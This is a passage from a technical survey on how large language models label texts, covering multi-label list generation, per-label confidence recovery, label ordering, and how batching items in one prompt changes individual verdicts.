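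One plausible reason is that the runner-up is often an alternative to the top label rather than an addition to it. Suppose "joy" and "optimism" are competing names for one feeling in a text that also expresses some sadness. At the first step, a model might give joy 0.60, optimism 0.35 and sadness 0.05. Once it has written "joy", optimism adds little, so sadness comes next. This would be a sensible use of the verdict channel, but it makes the first-step ranking a poor guide to the final list. The ranking does seem to be a better guide in larger models. On MFRC, among runners-up that appeared later in the list, the 70B instruct model's came directly next about 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for the 8B instruct model.

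The probabilities also did little to predict when the list would end. In most set-ups, the distributions looked the same whether or not the model was about to stop. On SemEval, the 70B instruct and fine-tuned models gave the runner-up more probability when they stopped than when they continued, the opposite of what one might expect. The examples in the prompt mattered more, as the share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share of worked examples with several labels.

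A simpler explanation for the missing signal is that Ma and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the labels with one another. In their format, the model decides whether to continue just after a label, when it writes either a comma or a closing bracket. The probability of the closing bracket may well be a better indicator of whether the model will stop, but they did not report it.

Second labels were less accurate on average than first labels, which fits the researchers' view that the models write the most likely label first. That ordering alone would make second labels less accurate, so the gap does not show that a wrong first label caused errors in the second. Attention weights, which control how much each earlier token contributes to the model's computation, are consistent with some influence. When the 8B instruct model wrote later labels on GoEmotions, it gave the average token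 in the label list more than eight times the weight of the average input token, though the much longer input still received about 80% of the total. These measurements do not show what the model would have written after a different first label.

The researchers also tested whether the model had already chosen its later labels when it wrote the first. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the labels the model would write from its internal state at the first label. They scored the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that are predicted. For the 70B instruct model on GoEmotions, F1 was 0.856 for the whole list but only 0.440 for labels after the first. For the 8B instruct model, the corresponding scores were 0.903 and 0.217.

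These drops support the researchers' conclusion that the models classify one label at a time. The tweet results fit that conclusion less well, because the 70B instruct model's score fell only from 0.844 to 0.758. The probes could already predict much of the later list when that model produced its first label for a tweet. The probes also used only the last layer, where the computation is closest to choosing the next token, so earlier layers could have contained information about later labels.

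### Recovering a confidence for each label

A user who wants to send uncertain labels to a human, or to accept only labels above some threshold, needs a confidence for each label. The probabilities behind a written list give only the confidence in each label conditional on the labels before it, and give none for labels that never appear. A low probability at the first step may mean that a label does not apply, or only that the model would list it later.

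Ma and colleagues tried several ways to recover the missing figures:

- **First-step scores.** They compared each label's logit at the first step with the logit for "none", and passed the difference through a sigmoid.
- **The written list.** They gave labels in the answer a probability just below 1 and all others a probability just above 0.
- **Maximum over all steps.** They took the highest probability that each label reached at any step of the answer.
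- **One query per label.** They showed the model the text with a single label and asked whether that label was "reasonable" or "unreasonable". With "yes" and "no", the model sometimes accepted only the more fitting of two applicable labels.

They compared the results with the choices of several human annotators. If two of three annotators chose "joy", the target for joy was about 0.67.

Their first measure, negative log-likelihood, penalises confident mistakes. For each label, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the method gave to an annotator's choice. A probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so lower values are better. The measure adds these values over the labels and averages the totals over annotators and texts.

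The second measure is F1 for each text, averaged over texts, and higher is better. F1 is twice the number of labels that the chosen and correct sets share, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. If the method chooses joy and surprise while the correct labels are joy and love, F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

| Method, with Llama 3 70B instruct | GoEmotions: negative log-likelihood | GoEmotions: F1 | MFRC: negative log-likelihood | MFRC: F1 |
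|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-step scores | 23.93 | 0.27 | 5.34 | 0.51 |
| Written list | 24.11 | 0.39 | 19.70 | 0.59 |
| Maximum over all steps | 4.04 | 0.39 | 2.32 | 0.63 |
| One query per label | 3.60 | 0.43 | 2.49 | 0.51 |

First-step scores did badly, as the runner-up results suggest. Taking the maximum over all steps did much better, and it needs access to the probabilities but no extra calls. Asking about each label separately was best on GoEmotions by both measures. On MFRC, its probabilities were reasonable, but its labels were worse than those in the written list.

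The written list's very poor likelihood scores are mostly a product of the scoring method. On GoEmotions, the list differed from an annotator's choices by 1.31 labels per text on average. The score of 24.11 implies that each difference added about 18.4, which corresponds to giving every label a probability within one hundred-millionth of 0 or 1. If the written labels had received 0.9 and the others 0.1, the same lists would have scored about 3.6 on GoEmotions and 3.0 on MFRC. On GoEmotions, that would match the separate queries and beat the maximum over steps, but both methods would still score better on MFRC. Much of their apparent gain over the written list therefore comes from using less extreme probabilities, and less of it from better identifying which labels are doubtful.

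An uninformative answer can also score well on likelihood alone. Giving all seven emotions a probability of 0.1, whatever the text, yields a negative log-likelihood of about 2.9 when one emotion applies. Ma and colleagues warn about such fixed answers and recommend reading the likelihood together with F1.

The results for the 8B instruct model are less favourable to separate queries. The maximum over steps beat them on both measures and both datasets, with an F1 of 0.39 against 0.22 on MFRC. The labels from separate queries were also slightly worse than those in the written list. The study used only Llama models and 200 test texts per dataset, so it can't settle which method is best, but it shows that removing the other labels from the answer doesn't guarantee better decisions.

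The maximum over steps uses only the list that the model actually wrote, whereas the marginal scores of Praharaj and Kasundra draw on many possible lists. Marginal scores helped both the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Guard 3. Compared with conditional scores, they raised AUROC, which measures ranking quality, from 0.876 to 0.934 on the synthetic texts and from 0.677 to 0.809 on BeaverTails. Praharaj and Kasundra caution that following the extra lists may be too slow for real-time moderation.

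A model can rank labels well and still give misleading confidences. Its confidences are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the labels to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* that the usual calibration checks can hide failures when most labels do not apply to most texts, because a model may look well calibrated by correctly giving thousands of irrelevant labels a probability near zero. They therefore grouped predictions that a label applies separately from predictions that it does not, and gave the two kinds equal weight.

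The researchers used this check to test Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on 5,000 news stories with 103 possible topics. Adding similar labelled stories to the prompt improved the models' choices and calibration. BERT, a much smaller and older model that the researchers had trained for the task, was still more accurate and better calibrated. The researchers measured the large models' confidence either from the probability of a label as the model wrote it or by prompting the model for a number, so other methods might narrow the gap.

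### Label order as a training choice

Perhaps trained models like those in these comparisons can also learn to write labels in an order that makes the later ones easier to choose.

Researchers first studied label order with classifier chains. *Multilabel Classification with R Package mlr* (2017) suggests putting easy labels before hard ones. *Tree-Based Dynamic Classifier Chains* (2021) reports that choosing a new order for each example clearly beat using one fixed order. A language model that lists its most confident label first does something similar, which may limit the damage from early mistakes.

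Averaging over many label orders is safer than guessing a good one, but it does not find the best order. In an example from Read and colleagues with six emotion labels, which can be ordered 720 ways, the combined chains performed better than the worst single order but worse than the best.

A related problem arises when a language model generates a set of labels, a task called conditional set generation. The set has no order, but the training text has to list its members in one. Madaan and colleagues chose orders based on how often labels occur together in the training data. Suppose every text labelled "volleyball" is also labelled "event", but only 5% of those labelled "event" are also labelled "volleyball". Their method puts "volleyball" first because it makes "event" certain, whereas many labels could follow "event". In general, it puts specific labels before general ones and allows unrelated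 labels in any order.

They also had the model write the number of labels before the labels, so that it explicitly decides when to stop first and the rest of the list can follow that decision. On two of the three tagging datasets, the length of the list matched the stated number about 95% of the time. Across the datasets, the stated number was correct for 61% of texts, so a model could match its stated number and still write too many or too few labels.

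Together, the two changes raised the F1 of T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, by about three points out of 100 on each dataset. Testing the changes separately with the smaller BART model showed that order mattered, but including the number of labels mattered more. Replacing the informative orders with random ones lowered F1 by 6% to 8%, and reversing them lowered it by 12% on average. Leaving out the number of labels lowered it by 10% to 40%.

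The benefit also appeared with prompting alone. Madaan and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with 24 worked examples and changed only the order of the labels in them. Compared with random orders, the informative orders raised F1 from 34 to 39.5 on one dataset and from 14.5 to 16.5 on another. These scores measure how well the model tags new texts, not what happens when the labels in a single answer are reordered.

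Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, isolated label order more cleanly. They kept the four most common labels in each dataset and trained models to write a decision on each label in a fixed order, with a separate training run for each of the 24 possible orders. They trained five models on toxic comments, and one of these, GPT-2, also on paper abstracts and GoEmotions comments.

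Over all seven combinations of model and dataset, average accuracy was 82.25% with the standard order, 81.36% with that order reversed and 84.27% with the best order. For the five toxicity models alone, the averages were 78.20%, 77.02% and 80.95%. The best order improved accuracy by 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B on toxicity, but by less than 0.2 points for GPT-2 on GoEmotions.

The figure for the best order overstates what a user could gain, because it is the highest of 24 results, picked after the fact. The highest of 24 noisy results would beat the standard order even if order had no effect. The best order also differed between models trained on the same toxic comments, with only Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 sharing one. If the gains came purely from how toxicity labels relate to each other, we would expect the models to agree more.

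A fairer test is to choose the order by a rule, before seeing the results. Yang and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Their rule starts with the label that has the highest mutual information with the input, adds that label to the input, and repeats. It reached 83.40%, 1.15 points above the standard order. The whole gain came from the toxicity dataset, because the rule picked the standard order on the other two. On a Chinese translation of the toxic comments, the average rose from 74.16% to 76.34%.

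The gain is more certain than the explanation for it. The researchers estimate mutual information by counting how often each input occurs with each label. When every comment in the training set is different, each comment determines its label, so the formula reduces to the uncertainty of the label. The rule then starts with the label whose frequency is closest to 50%. This order may be useful, but the first label is not necessarily the easiest to infer from the text or the most helpful for predicting the others.

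### Reading all labels from one step

Ordering helps only because the labels are related. *Multilabel Classification with R Package mlr* points out that chains cannot gain from linking independent labels, and Madaan and colleagues found no benefit from their method in simulations with independent labels. On their real datasets, BART with informative orders and a stated number of labels beat classifiers that predicted every label independently. This favours using label dependence, though the comparison was uneven because the independent classifiers had to return the same number of labels for every text. As the earlier two-label example showed, a later decision can be less accurate when greedy decoding treats an uncertain label as settled.

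Several systems from 2026 try to avoid that risk by scoring all the labels before writing any. In *Koa-decision*, Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026) give each label its own special token and train a model to answer with exactly one token. For tagging, they propose training the model to spread its probability over all the labels that apply, and then selecting labels from that single distribution. They cite Ma and colleagues' findings as a reason to avoid writing labels in sequence.

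This removes the verdict channel, but the softmax still makes the labels share a total probability of 1. If the correct labels split it evenly, two get 0.5 each and five get 0.2 each, so a threshold of 0.3 would accept both of the two but none of the five. Dai and colleagues do not specify how to spread the probability or select the labels, and they report no results for tagging. Their evidence that one-step answers are fast and accurate comes from tasks with one right label.

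*GLiGuard* (2026), a moderation model, avoids competition between labels by giving each one a separate sigmoid. It processes the text and all the label names together, so a label's score can depend on which other labels are available, but not on the decisions made about them.

A label's position can still affect its score when all the labels are scored together. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, used models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Kumar listed all the labels in one prompt, left every answer blank and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each blank. The first label came out positive for 99.4% of GoEmotions comments and for every story in a Reuters news collection. No answers had been filled in yet, so earlier verdicts could not have caused this. Giving each label its own prompt removed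 the problem and raised the average F1 per label on Reuters from 10.9 to 38.2 out of 100.

Kumar then tried to reintroduce dependence between the labels. Starting from the separate answers, he repeatedly reconsidered each label in light of the current answers for the others. Performance fell in every configuration he tried. The labels may well have been related, but without training for the task, these models could not improve by using each other's uncertain answers.

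LinkedIn's system for tagging member profiles prevents both kinds of interference within a single pass. The system, described in *From Generation to Scoring* (2026), puts a profile and hundreds of possible qualifications in one input, but blocks each qualification from drawing on the others and gives them all the same position relative to the profile. Reordering the qualifications changed at most 0.01% of its decisions, while a model that wrote the answers as a list changed at least 86 times as many. With 45,000 training pairs, the new system agreed with the reference labels as well as the list-writing model did with about 210,000. The design discards links between labels, but LinkedIn doesn't need them because it wants each decision to depend only on the profile and the qualification in question.

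## Twenty-five items judged in one prompt

A question on a science test is how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance. The expected answer is that the optimum lies within the range. One student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", and a human grader marked this correct. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, also graded it correct when Xie and Alanwar submitted it alone. When they submitted it in three random batches, each with 24 other answers, the model graded it only partially correct in two of them.

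The model's confidence did not indicate that its verdict would change. It gave "correct" a probability of 0.97 when it judged the answer alone, and "partial" probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85 in the two batches. Renaming the items did not change the verdict, either alone or in the first batch, nor did rewording the instruction for that batch.

The other 24 answers have no bearing on this one, so a different batch should not change its grade.

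People accept the risk of order effects mainly to save money. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, calculate that coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls with one text and one variable per prompt, but 4,000 with 25 texts and all four variables per prompt. *Retrieval-to-abstraction LLM-assisted literature synthesis* screened reports of digital-health trials with 25 titles per prompt, a number chosen after pilot tests.

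### The same items in new batches

Xie and Alanwar measured how often a change of batch changes a decision. They sampled 2,000 items for each of three tasks:

- **Harm.** The model rated social-media comments on a five-level scale. The decision was whether to flag the comment, which required at least the level for insults or harassment aimed at a person.
- **Grading.** The model graded short science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct. The decision was whether the answer was correct.
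- **Stars.** The model guessed from the text of a Yelp review how many stars the customer gave. The decision was whether the rating was four or more.

The prompts for grading and stars stated that each item is judged on its own.

Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged each of the 2,000 items alone and in batches of 25. Three random partitions each divided the items into 80 batches. The models used greedy decoding and wrote one digit per item, in the order of the prompt.

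For comparison, the researchers measured baselines on unchanged batches. They renamed the items, reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel to measure the effect of rounding differences in the hardware. Rounding alone changed 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions on the harm and grading tasks. They later ran four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on those two tasks.

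The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed in a new partition, next to the largest of the baselines.

| Model | Harm: new batches | Harm: baseline | Grading: new batches | Grading: baseline | Stars: new batches | Stars: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
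| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 21.7 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 4.7 | – | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 1.8 | – | – |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 4.3 | – | – |

New batches changed 11% to 22% of the five smaller models' decisions on harm and grading, while the largest baseline changed 4.2% to 8.4%. The larger models' decisions generally changed less often, at 5.9% to 14.6%, but on harm, more of Qwen3-32B's decisions changed than Qwen3-4B's.

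On star ratings, new batches changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions, partly because the models are good at the task and partly because of where the cut-off lies. The written rating changed for 16% to 21% of reviews, but about four fifths of those changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cut-off, such as four stars and five. The result is therefore less reassuring for someone who needs the exact number of stars. Xie and Alanwar had required an excess of at least 2 points over the baselines before calling the effect general. No model's excess on star ratings was that large, so they limit their claim to judgments with real ambiguity.

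Smaller batches help only modestly. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions on harm and grading differed from the decision the model made when it judged the item alone. With fifty items, 12% to 23% did.

### Neighbour order, slot and membership

Moving an item to a new random batch changes three things at once: which other items share the prompt (the batch membership), the order of those other items, and the item's own slot. Xie and Alanwar separated these by changing some while holding the others fixed.

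The method relies on a link between flips and variance. Suppose the model flags a comment in a share p of all the batches it could appear in. Two random batches disagree about the comment with probability 2p(1 − p). This flip rate is twice the variance of the yes-or-no decision. If p is 0.8, the batches disagree 32% of the time. Because a random partition draws the three factors independently, the variance is a sum of separate parts, so flip rates can be subtracted from one another.

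For example, entirely new batches changed 15.5% of Granite's decisions on harm, averaged over the three pairs of partitions. Reordering a batch with the same members changed 13.4%, so membership accounts for 2.1 points. Keeping the item in its slot but giving it new neighbours changed 13.3%, so the slot accounts for 2.2 points. The remaining 11.2 points come from the order of the neighbours and any interaction between slot and membership. A further condition kept the item in its slot and reordered the same neighbours, and its results indicated that neighbour order explained practically all of the remainder.

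The other combinations of model and task gave similar results. Neighbour order accounted for 62% to 80% of the flips, the slot for 5% to 17%, and membership for at most 14%. Most of the instability therefore comes from reordering the same items. But membership still matters when choosing a remedy, because reordering items within a fixed batch cannot average out its effect.

The researchers also estimated these shares with a threshold model. It assumes that each item has a hidden score that moves a little with its context, and that the model says yes when the score exceeds a cut-off. If the context contributes a share D of the variance of the scores, and the cut-off is at the median, two contexts disagree on the following share of decisions:

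flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π

A context that contributes 1% of the variance in scores flips 4.5% of decisions, and one that contributes 10% flips 14.4%. When the context's share of the variance is small, the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of that share, so even slight changes in the scores are enough to change many decisions.

Neighbour order accounts for 42% to 69% of this hidden variance, the slot for 9% to 32%, and membership for 1% to 25%. A later run graded every batch in nine different orders, which narrowed the estimate for membership to between 11% and 22%.

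When an item kept its slot and its neighbours changed places, 4.0% of decisions changed in the first slot, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% in the seventh, thirteenth, nineteenth and twenty-fifth. Since no earlier verdict can affect the first one, this suggests that earlier verdicts cause much of the instability in later slots.

The gap may also arise because the text channel is weaker for the first item. These models process text from left to right, so they process the first item's text with no neighbours before it and every later item's text with some neighbours already in the context. Xie and Alanwar later separated the channels by editing unfinished answers and found that both contribute. Flip rates in the other four slots differ by less than two points, so the effect does not seem to build up much as the list gets longer.

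The first slot also affected their analysis. The membership measure they had fixed in advance gave this unusually stable slot five times its proper weight and put the share at 22% to 44%. With the correct weights, the same measure gave 10% to 30%.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Most users would check a batched judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. The invented verdicts below show how that check can miss the problem. Two runs grade the same eight students but group them into different batches.

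| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eva | Finn | Gita | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grade | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| First run | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Second run | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |

Each run passes four of the eight students, wrongly failing one and wrongly passing one, so each gets six right. Any summary based on these counts would be identical for the two runs. But the runs make their errors on different students, so Ana, Ben, Eva and Finn, half the group, get different results. At the error rates of 20% to 38% that Xie and Alanwar measured on harm and grading, two runs could disagree in this way on as many as 41% to 74% of the items.

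In their data, batching had little effect on how well the five smaller models ranked the items, as measured by AUROC against the human labels. The largest fall was from 0.805 to 0.772, for GLM-4-9B on harm, and the largest rise was 0.010. In six of the ten combinations of model and task, the change was too large to be sampling noise. Most validation checks would still not flag changes of this size, even though 11% to 22% of the decisions depended on the partition.

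For the larger models, batching raised AUROC on harm by 0.011 to 0.057, with GLM-4-32B rising from 0.800 to 0.857. Much of the gain came from fewer ties. When these models rated comments alone, they gave 36% to 52% of them the same rating, level 3, and AUROC counts a tie between a harmful and a harmless comment as half a success. In batches, the share at level 3 fell to between 21% and 39%. When the researchers replaced the written digit with the average of the five levels weighted by the model's probabilities, which has no ties, batching changed AUROC by only −0.023 to +0.012 across harm and grading. A user who validated GLM-4-32B on labelled comments would have concluded that batching improved it, even though 11.1% of its decisions changed from one set of batches to another.

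AUROC also does not depend on where the cut-off falls, and batching can move many items across it in the same direction. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of comments when it judged them alone and 31% in batches. In an earlier sample of 2,000 comments, it flagged 58% of those that targeted people's race when it judged them alone and 35% in batches. On the same kind of comment, GLM-4-9B's rate rose from 49% alone to 55% in batches. Batching could therefore make a moderation team much more lenient or somewhat stricter towards racial abuse, depending on the model.

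Pipal and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets with expert labels and found that six lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets per prompt. On one task, sorting tweets by topic, several models became more accurate as the batches grew, possibly because seeing more tweets helped them tell the topics apart. The study supports batching for estimates of overall proportions or trends. But it used a single shuffled order and compared only accuracies, so we can't tell from it how many individual tweets the models would have labeled differently in another order.

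In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models read titles and abstracts from five software-engineering literature reviews and decide which studies to include, either one at a time or in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's individual decisions, depending on the review.

In one review, batching improved Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46. This score combines the share of relevant studies found with the share of included studies that are relevant, and gives more weight to the first. The model found 29 relevant studies that it had missed before, but 85 other decisions got worse, because it missed 13 relevant studies that it had found before and included 72 more irrelevant ones. Finding more relevant studies may well be worth the extra reading, but someone who saw only the F2 score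 would not know that 13 had been lost.

### Confident verdicts also flip

Xie and Alanwar tested how much a model's confidence protects its decisions from changing between partitions. They called an item unsure if the probability of a positive decision was between 0.1 and 0.9 when the model judged it alone. On harm and grading, unsure items flipped 14% to 38% of the time, and sure items flipped 6% to 21% of the time. Batching the sure items and judging only the unsure ones separately may therefore still produce flips.

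Confidence helps, but not enough to make batching safe for the rest. The strategy is also impractical because these confidences came from separate queries, and a user who had already run those would have no reason to batch. The model's confidence inside a batch is not an obvious substitute, since the model gave the student's answer at the start of this section a wrong verdict with a probability of 1.00.

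### Neighbours as a standard of comparison

Random batches show how often verdicts change but show little about the direction of the change. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, deliberately chose which documents came before the ones they were testing. They asked models to score documents from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. Humans had scored every target document 2. The researchers placed either documents that humans had scored 0 or documents that humans had scored 3 before the targets. The targets kept the same positions, and only the documents before them differed.

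An OpenAI model, which the paper calls both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, gave the targets an average score of 1.67 after four irrelevant documents and 1.08 after four highly relevant ones. With eight targets after eight documents, the averages were 2.06 and 1.29. The researchers call this threshold priming, after a similar effect in human assessors, who become stricter after seeing good documents.

This is the opposite of anchoring, which would pull later scores towards the earlier ones. If both tendencies exist, they could partly cancel out. One of the four models, LLaMa2-70B, did show an effect in the direction of anchoring with the longer batches, but it was only about 0.05 points. The design can't separate the effect of the earlier documents from the effect of the model's verdicts on them, because the two changed together.

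The shift of 0.6 to 0.8 points is much larger than the small membership share in Xie and Alanwar's experiment would suggest, probably because a random batch of 25 usually contains a mixture, whereas these batches began with a run of documents of one kind. Real batches are often closer to the second case, since search results arrive with the best first and comments from one discussion tend to resemble each other. In Xie and Alanwar's test on Chinese comments, grouping the comments by topic instead of leaving them in file order changed 6.7% of decisions on one dataset and 8.7% on another. Rewording the rules changed 5.8% and 7.1%.

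Hida and colleagues found that batching raised the share of studies Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points in the four reviews where fewer than a fifth of the studies were relevant. In the remaining review, where 53% were relevant, batching lowered the share by 25.3 points. Comparison between neighbouring studies might explain this pattern. Llama may have been drifting towards a moderate number of inclusions per batch, but this is a guess because only one review was balanced. Telling the model the true share of relevant studies did not correct the pattern.

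### Order effects without earlier verdicts

Order can matter even when earlier verdicts carry no information. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied models that score search results so that a later step can keep everything above a cut-off. For their open models, they filled in an answer template with the same placeholder grade for every passage and read the model's probabilities for the possible grades at each place. The models wrote no scores themselves, so the earlier grades in the context were always identical.

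Each search had 100 candidate passages, split into five prompts of 20. The researchers shuffled the candidates ten times and compared the sets that passed the cut-off. They measured overlap as the number of passages kept under both orders divided by the number kept under at least one. For example, two sets of ten that share eight passages have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67.

Five versions of Qwen3-4B, each trained differently, were almost equally good at ranking, differing by at most 0.010 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. But their overlaps ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. Ranking quality depends on which passages come near the top, and a small change in score often moves a passage across the cut-off without changing which passages are near the top. Training penalized the most stable version for giving the same passage different scores in different orders.

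The passages were shuffled before they were divided into prompts, so the shuffling changed which passages shared a prompt as well as their order and slots. The experiment therefore can't show that order alone caused the instability, but it does rule out the model's earlier verdicts as the cause.

Xie and Alanwar's test on Chinese comments supports the same conclusion. It used a closed moderation model that returns a probability for each comment without writing a list. Putting 16 comments in one request changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions on the two datasets, while rerunning the same batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%.

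A model can be built to avoid some of this interference. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 small models that answer several questions about one text and return probabilities for each. For 19 of them, the answer to a question did not depend on which other questions were in the request. Feng traces the two exceptions to how those models process a batch. The test varied only the questions and kept the text the same, so a model that passes could still be sensitive to other comments in the text.

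### Larger commercial models

Most of the detailed evidence is about models small enough to run on one graphics card. Studies of larger commercial models are less complete, and none covers models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

In Hida and colleagues' experiment, batching changed an average of 5.7% of GPT-5-mini's decisions, with a range of 1.3% to 14.0%, compared with 16.0% of Llama's. The GPT-5-mini figures may overstate the effect of batching, because adding one sentence to the prompt about the expected share of relevant studies also changed 0.5% to 6.3% of its decisions on single items and 0.9% to 9.3% in batches. The same sentence changed none of Llama's 6,642 batched decisions, so random variation is unlikely to explain Llama's higher rate.

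In Frohmann and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.4 ranked passages better than any of the models they had trained, but the sets it kept under different orders had an overlap of only 0.707, compared with 0.835 for their most stable small model. Some of the difference between orders may be ordinary variation between runs, because they had to use the provider's default sampling settings. When another model answered questions using the five passages GPT-5.4 had scored highest, the final answer changed between orders 9.4% of the time, less than for any other system they tested. Ties were very common in GPT-5.4's scores, however, and the rate rose to 20% when the software broke them by prompt order.

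*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on items presented one after another in a conversation. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each test item followed 5 to 50 other questions and answers, and in the main conditions 90% of those answers were the same. This history shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much for items whose answers were uncertain when the model judged them alone. The effect on GPT-5.2 was half as large as on the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. Five earlier answers had as much influence as fifty. This fits Xie and Alanwar's finding that flip rates were similar in all slots after the first.

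Two studies tested leading models on much longer lists. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 all succeeded less often as the number of items grew, and that no model succeeded more than 40% of the time with 1,000 or more. Models did better at screening medical abstracts. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 790 abstracts in one prompt, and it still found 98% of the relevant ones. GPT-5 found 95% reading abstracts one at a time and 97% to 99% in batches of 10 to 200, but failed to return a usable answer for 400.

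So few relevant abstracts were missed that not many decisions about them can have depended on the batch. Decisions about the irrelevant abstracts could have varied more, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly included about 5% of them at a batch size of 100. Fagerberg and colleagues ran each batch size ten times but always kept the abstracts in the same order, so they could not tell whether a different order would have changed which irrelevant abstracts were included. Reshuffling the abstracts for half of the runs would have tested this without requiring more runs.

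## Editing the earlier verdicts to isolate their effect

Reordering a batch usually changes the earlier verdicts along with the order of the texts. Natural batches that differ only in their verdicts are almost impossible to find, because the model bases its verdicts on the texts. Xie and Alanwar therefore edited the verdicts in the model's half-finished answers.

### Stopping just before the verdict

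The experiment used the five smaller models and 200 target items per task. Each target appeared once as the thirteenth item in a batch of 25 and once as the last, among randomly chosen neighbours. A second batch, with the same target but different neighbours, supplied replacement texts and verdicts.

The model first answers the batch normally. The researchers then cut its answer off just before the target's digit, change some of the earlier text, and run the model on the edited version to get the probability of each possible digit. They sum the probabilities of the digits that count as a positive decision and call the decision positive if the total is at least 0.5.

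For example, the harm scale runs from 0 to 4, and a comment is flagged at 2 or above. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05 to scores of 2, 3 and 4, the total is 0.65 and the comment is flagged. If editing the earlier verdicts lowers these probabilities to 0.30, 0.12 and 0.03, the total falls to 0.45 and the comment is no longer flagged.

The researchers replaced the earlier digits and kept every text to measure the effect of the verdicts alone. To measure the effect of the neighbours' texts, they replaced those texts and kept the digits. With no edit, the procedure should return the model's original verdict, and on harm and grading it did so 97.8% to 99.5% of the time. Most of the exceptions were near-ties between two digits. The researchers compared every edit with this unedited rerun, so the exceptions do not count as effects.

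### What the edits changed

Swapping in the other batch's verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, depending on the model and task. Swapping in its texts changed 9% to 26%, and swapping in both changed 9% to 22%. The table adds the finer edits, with the range and approximate average over ten model-task pairs (five models, each on the harm and grading tasks).

| Edit | Decisions changed, range (%) | Average (%) |
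|---|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from another batch | 7–23 | 15 |
| Neighbours' texts from another batch | 9–26 | 17 |
| Both from another batch | 9–22 | 13 |
| Model's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19 | 13 |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by those from separate queries | 2–12 | 7 |
| Earlier verdicts one level lower | 8–54 | 28 |
| Earlier verdicts one level higher | 5–33 | 14 |
| Target answered first | 6–22 | 14 |
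| Neighbours' texts replaced by dashes | 12–41 | 21 |
| Earlier verdicts all at the lowest level | 24–69 | 44 |
| Texts replaced by dashes, verdicts all at the lowest level | 10–36 | 19 |

Both channels clearly matter, and neither is consistently stronger. Shuffling the earlier verdicts leaves the number of each verdict unchanged, yet it changed roughly 70% to 95% as many decisions as swapping in verdicts from another batch. The overall balance of harsh and lenient verdicts therefore explains little of the swap's effect. Which verdict is paired with which text, or which verdicts come just before the target, seems to matter more.

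The last two rows support the same conclusion. Setting all the earlier verdicts to the lowest level changed 24% to 69% of decisions when the neighbours' texts were present. When dashes replaced the texts, the same edit changed fewer decisions in nine of the ten combinations, and about as few as the dashes did alone. The model may be treating each earlier text and its verdict as an example of how to apply the scale, and a low score beside a dash would not provide such an example. Xie and Alanwar do not rely on these extreme edits, because a model is unlikely to write such a list itself.

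The results count changed decisions without giving their direction, so most of them are equally consistent with a pull towards the earlier verdicts and a push away from them. In a few cases, the percentages limit the possible directions. For example, Granite graded about 59% of the student answers as correct in ordinary batches, so only the other 41% could change to correct. Lowering the earlier verdicts by one level changed 54% of its decisions. If the 200 targets resemble the full sample, at least 13% of the decisions must have moved down from correct, in the same direction as the edit.

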